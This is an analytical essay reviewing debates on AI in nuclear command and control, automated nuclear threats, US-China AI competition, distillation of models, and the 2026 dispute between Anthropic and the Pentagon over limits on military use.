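The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear and other global dangers, covered the article two weeks after it appeared. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) wrote that Lowther and McGiffin clearly seemed to favor the AI option. Michael Horowitz, who was not yet at the Pentagon, told the magazine that no country had fought a nuclear missile war, so designers would have to train a warning system entirely on simulated data. He doubted that the United States would build such a system, because a country that is sure it can retaliate can tolerate less warning time.

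In October 2019, Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had turned the earlier article into a straw man. He said that its provocative title was meant to draw attention to a neglected subject and that AI was only one of four options. His better argument was that skeptics expect perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and fall into groupthink. He wrote that the country had avoided nuclear disaster through layers of checks and that AI would need the same. That is reasonable, but each layer takes time, and the lack of time was the reason for considering AI.

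Air University, the Air Force's center for professional education, reposted the article, though that doesn't mean the Air Force endorsed it. The Nation quoted it to explain why automated decisions appeal to some people. The Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* similarly traced the push for automation to a changed view of the threats facing the United States.

None of this shows that the article changed policy. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp reported that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

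### Help with warning, but not with launch

Several authors have taken the middle position that AI should help detect an attack but not decide whether to launch. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019), Reiner and Wehsener, who worked at a Bay Area think tank, identified about 99 of the systems that make up American nuclear command and control. After interviewing experts, they judged that about 39 percent of these could plausibly use deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The candidates included radios and signal processing.

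They estimated from this that more than 93 systems might eventually use it. They seem to have applied their 39 percent to the highest available estimate of the total, 240 systems. The lowest estimate, 107, would give about 42. They also said that no designer had told them of any plan to do this. Their most useful question was how errors add up when many slightly unreliable systems pass information to one another.

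Depp and Scharre showed how hard it can be to separate warning from decision. Suppose an algorithm detects signs that an enemy is fueling a missile. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion, which may be wrong. A president could then make the final decision personally and still depend on a programmer's choice of words. People also tend to over-trust machines, and having someone in charge is not always enough. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even though people were in the loop both times.

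They also wanted the Pentagon to rule out nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Launching a nuclear missile is a decision to strike, but the military might send out a drone bomber only as a signal, and it has lost control of drones before. In 2017 an Army drone lost contact with its operators in southern Arizona and flew more than 600 miles, to Denver.

In a January 2024 article, Depp and Scharre urged the United States to explicitly reject dead hand systems. Ten weeks later, War on the Rocks ran a second article by Lowther and McGiffin, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever". Its title was even stronger than the first article's, although Lowther had complained in 2019 that readers missed the nuance behind that one.

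### Would an automated threat work?

The argument had mostly concerned defense until August 2026, when Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* whether an aggressor could use automation for blackmail. Threatening a nuclear-armed country is hard because everyone knows that carrying out the threat would be suicidal. But a computer won't hold back for that reason unless someone programs it to. A leader who hands over the decision makes the threat more believable, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

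They tested this on more than 100 members of the British parliament and more than 1,000 British citizens. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. In one version Vladimir Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect the intervention.

Automation made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would fire. It made members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, a net shift of about ten people. But on average, the members of parliament did not find the automated threat more believable. The underlying paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), reports that they put the chance of a Russian launch at 38.5 percent with Putin in control and 39.1 percent with a computer in control.

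This fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making threats more credible. The authors suggest that members of parliament may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. They did not test either explanation.

The paper also shows how much the results depend on who answers and how the question is worded. In the first survey, 800 citizens were told outright that a computer and not Putin would make the final decision. Automation raised belief in the threat by 12.3 points, slightly less than the figure in the essay. A second survey, of about 1,060 citizens, dropped that sentence. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on support for crossing Putin's red line. The 117 members of parliament read the same milder wording and showed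 the opposite pattern.

Because Schwartz and Horowitz randomly assigned the versions, or their order, they have fairly good evidence that the idea of automation can affect people's answers. Inferring what a government would do is much harder. They told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, but in a real crisis that might be the main uncertainty. A country that gains from such a threat also has a reason to bluff. And a prime minister, rather than most members of parliament, would make the decision, with secret intelligence, pressure from allies and British nuclear weapons to threaten in return.

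Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the problem of bluffing and call the effects "meaningful but modest". They think NATO countries should prepare for such threats but never build such a system themselves.

### Promises that are hard to check

In 2022, the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

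Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls this an agreement. But Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". He said the two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which he still counted as a win by the standards of arms control between the two countries. Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control expert, said on the same podcast that China is rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the statement "low-hanging fruit", because leaders are unlikely to want a computer to take this power from them.

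The promise may also cover less than it seems to. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, a human still makes the decision, but in advance. A government could use Horowitz's reasoning about the Phalanx gun to say that a president who approves a list of responses and turns on the system has exercised human judgment. Horowitz rejects automated nuclear launch, however, because the stakes are so much higher. Depp and Scharre think American policy already appears to prohibit a dead hand, but they wanted the government to say so.

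They also saw a case for a law, because a later administration could drop a policy without asking Congress. In April 2023, a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill to deny funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Congress had set a precedent in the 1980s by requiring an "affirmative human decision" for strategic missile defenses.

An American law would not bind Russia or China, so Schwartz and Horowitz propose a treaty whose members would also write the ban into their own laws. They admit that verifying compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible. Inspectors would need to see the software, and no nuclear state is likely to show its code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it. The same secrecy would hamper a blackmailer, who has to convince others that an automated system exists.

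A treaty could still discourage cheating, but Schwartz and Horowitz also want to reduce the temptation to automate. They recommend that nuclear states make their forces better able to survive a first strike, so they have less to fear from a surprise attack. Depp and Scharre gave the United States the same advice, and it was also the first of the four options in Lowther and McGiffin's original article.

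## How have its authors treated competition with China and the AI companies?

Many arguments for quickly adopting military AI start from the claim that the United States is in a race with China. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, a June essay for Cogs of War, takes the race for granted. He writes that the Pentagon will have a strategic advantage as long as American companies lead the world in frontier models. Five years earlier, Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, denied that there was an arms race.

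### Is there an arms race?

Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more countries of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Even if all of that had been new money, it would have added less than one percentage point to the growth in military spending.

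The estimate is rough. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the site, Dahm (2020) put direct AI spending in the following year's budget proposal at only $841 million, and noted that this left out the AI inside weapons programs. Both figures are far too small for an arms race in Wallace's sense. In late 2025, Scharre still put AI at barely 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

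But this only shows that AI isn't driving up military budgets. The two countries could still be racing to build AI or put it to use, and Scharre accepted that they might be in a broader technology race. He left out private investment because most of it doesn't go into weapons. That choice was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now. If Elbaum is right that the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, much of the money behind military AI is outside defense budgets.

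Scharre did think the competition was dangerous. He called it a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond and everyone may end up worse off. He feared, among other things, that militaries would field AI before testing it properly. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

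The Osprey's managers were trying to meet a funding deadline, not to beat a foreign rival, so the case provides little evidence about the effects of a race. It does show that a military can cut corners without one. A slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent this either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

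Scharre advised governments not to talk about an "AI arms race", because such talk might encourage other countries to take shortcuts. Defense Secretary Hegseth, however, has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. It also quotes him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

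The value of a lead depends partly on what one expects from AI. In another essay for the site, *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) divides people who work on AI and national security into the three camps in his title. The sprinters make the most aggressive assumptions. A lead of a few months could matter enormously if they are right, but would matter much less if armed forces take years to absorb each new model.

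### What China's military means by "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese officers also write about a race. Dahm, a retired Navy intelligence officer, read articles from China's official military press and found that in 2020 the writers all believed China was well behind the United States. They cited the Pentagon's AI strategy and its new AI center as signs of American ambition. That same year, Will Roper, the Air Force's chief buyer, warned Americans about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Each side was using the other's programs as a reason to hurry, much as the security dilemma predicts.

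The Chinese military calls war that relies on AI "intelligentized" warfare. The term builds on an older one, "informationized" warfare, in which the side that controls information has the advantage. In its 2019 defense white paper, China said that intelligentized warfare was beginning to emerge. Dahm argues that the new idea extends the old one more than it replaces it.

He describes a two-step plan. Chinese forces would first attack the networks that connect an enemy's sensors, commanders and weapons, using physical strikes and other means. They would then destroy the isolated units with long-range precision weapons. AI would matter most in the first step. Modern military networks are too complex for people to analyze during a battle, but software might identify the few points where an attack would do the most damage. If those attacks paralyzed the enemy, the second step might hardly be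 needed. One proposed tactic uses autonomous machines that hide near important targets and stay dormant until someone activates them.

Dahm thinks Americans pay too much attention to drones that kill and too little to this attack on networks. He wants the Pentagon to use AI to defend its own networks and disrupt China's. He treats his sources cautiously, because articles in the official press have the military's tacit approval but aren't orders, and their authors often disagree. Several insist that humans must keep the dominant role. This counts somewhat against the claim by Brecher and colleagues that America's adversaries have fewer scruples about autonomous weapons, though what officers publish in peacetime is weak evidence of what they would do in a war.

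In a later essay for the site, *New Tech, New Concepts*, Takagi, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, argues that the central aim of intelligentized warfare is to control the enemy's will directly. In one of his examples, taken from the Chinese strategist Pang Hongliang, a tiny robot, perhaps disguised as a small animal, slips into the rooms of a president or a general and threatens them or their families at the right moment. Meanwhile, disinformation prepares the public to accept whatever their leaders concede. Takagi thinks China might find this attractive because a conventional invasion of Taiwan would be difficult and could bring the United States into a long war.

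Takagi overstates Pang's influence. He says that Xi Jinping officially adopted Pang's theory, but his evidence is that the government began using the term in 2019, and he concedes that it has never published an official definition. Using the term doesn't commit China to building the robots Pang describes. Takagi also points out that Americans once mistook *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book that two Chinese colonels published privately, for a national strategy.

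Takagi is better on whether the idea would work. In the 1920s the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing cities would terrify citizens into making their governments surrender, but in the Second World War no country surrendered because of it. Germany's use of tanks, however, did surprise France. He doesn't claim to know whether AI will turn out like the bomber or the tank.

Dahm and Takagi also mean different things by a "cognitive" advantage. Dahm mostly means the ability to understand a battle and adapt faster than the enemy, which the Pentagon can counter with better networks. Takagi's definition includes frightening leaders and manipulating voters, and he wants the United States and its allies to treat human thinking as a field of operations alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. That would be a much larger job, and a more delicate one in a democracy, because the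 armed forces could end up trying to influence what their own citizens believe.

### Copying a model from its answers

The United States has tried to slow China down by restricting the hardware that AI needs. It began banning exports of high-end chips in 2022, and by June 2026 Congress was advancing a bill to limit its rivals' ability to make such chips themselves. Elbaum thinks these controls leave a gap, because a Chinese company can send questions to an American model and train its own model to imitate the answers. This is called distillation, and it works even if the American company keeps its model's inner workings secret.

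Elbaum calls distillation a major reason Chinese models have caught up. He cites the Stanford *AI Index*, which reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Arena ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, which is a reasonable test of a chatbot but a weaker measure of a model's ability to plan an air campaign or find a weakness in a network. The figures also don't show why the gap shrank, since Chinese companies have talented researchers of their own.

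One of Elbaum's examples contains an important error. He says that Stanford researchers distilled Meta's Llama, which had cost $82,000 to train, into a similar model for $600. The researchers actually took the trained Llama model and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. Distillation saved them the expense of getting people to write good examples, but somebody still had to build the underlying model.

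A company that wants to match the frontier still needs many chips to train a strong base model and to run the finished model for its users. Chip controls can therefore slow a company that distills, even if they slow it less than one that does everything itself. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. That fits Elbaum's account, because nobody can copy a model before they can use it, but a chip shortage could cause the same delay.

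Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaisons inside the leading AI companies. When the liaisons saw an important new capability coming, the Pentagon would arrange with the company to use the model before the public could. It would then keep refining the model with fresh data from military operations, subject to automated safety checks. Booz Allen, the section's sponsor, sells this kind of refinement work.

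A period of exclusive use would temporarily deal with the problem he describes, because outsiders couldn't distill the model without access to it. But the period would have to last longer than the Pentagon takes to test the model and connect it to its own systems. Elbaum accepts that a better model is not enough without this work. Trying to finish before the period ended could also encourage the shortcuts that Scharre warned about, and soldiers would be using a model before millions of ordinary users had the chance to find its faults. The company would also have to delay selling its best product to other customers.

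### From Project Maven to the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon has had trouble with AI companies before. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to sort drone video with software, and Google helped build it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Scharre wrote in 2021 that American officials said too little about the risks of military AI, and suggested they might be afraid of discouraging engineers from working with the military.

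Google later returned to military work. In July 2025, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each agreed to develop military uses for their models, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

Lawfare reported that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered new AI contracts to include permission for "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic wanted to do military work but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Emails between its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, later came out in court. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* that they show the dispute was over these limits, not access to the model.

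Amodei publicly refused to give way on February 26. The next day, on the eve of the Iran war, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and announced punishments, Fortune (2026) reported. In letters dated March 3, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". The laws it used were meant to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and Quartz (2026) found that the government had never used the label against an American company. The designation barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth allowed six months to phase Claude out, and American forces kept using it against Iran.

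A federal judge in California largely blocked the designation in late March. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled it unlawful and ordered the Pentagon to remove it. According to a CNN report quoted by the naval blogger CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and denied it due process under the Fifth.

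### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace the head of a private company. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Michael said one company could not be in charge of "the rules and the policies of the United States military". An officer who depends on software also needs to know that its maker won't object halfway through an operation. CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, reports in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the Pentagon also believes it needs the most capable models without guardrails to stay ahead of its competitors.

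Anthropic can answer that "lawful" is too loose a limit. Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a promise to obey the law would not keep Claude out of them. Anthropic also probably knows Claude's weaknesses better than any customer does. If it thinks Claude is too unreliable to choose whom to kill, it has good reason not to sell it for that purpose, and the government can still buy from another company.

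Both arguments are strong, and they conflict less than the dispute suggests. The government can insist on its terms and the company can decline them, but the accountability argument doesn't justify punishing a company for declining. Lin's ruling left roughly this position in place, since she wrote that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers.

Her ruling protects Anthropic better than it protects the limits Anthropic wanted. Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's deals with other companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Michael said in September that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found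 an adequate replacement. Michael's figure and their doubt could both be right if the remaining 10 percent includes the systems that are hardest to change.

If companies don't set the limits, the Pentagon has to be able to judge for itself what a model can safely do. In 2021, Scharre thought better testing was the most important near-term step it could take. He cited a 2019 RAND study that found the Pentagon's testing methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Kane and Chaudhry's complaint about evaluation staff suggests the Pentagon's testing still needs to improve.

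Elbaum's liaisons could help with this if they learned about a model's faults as well as its new capabilities. But they would depend on companies to be open with them, and his essay came out three months after the Pentagon blacklisted one of the three companies he named. Engineers may not share their doubts about a model with a customer that treats a refusal as a threat to national security.
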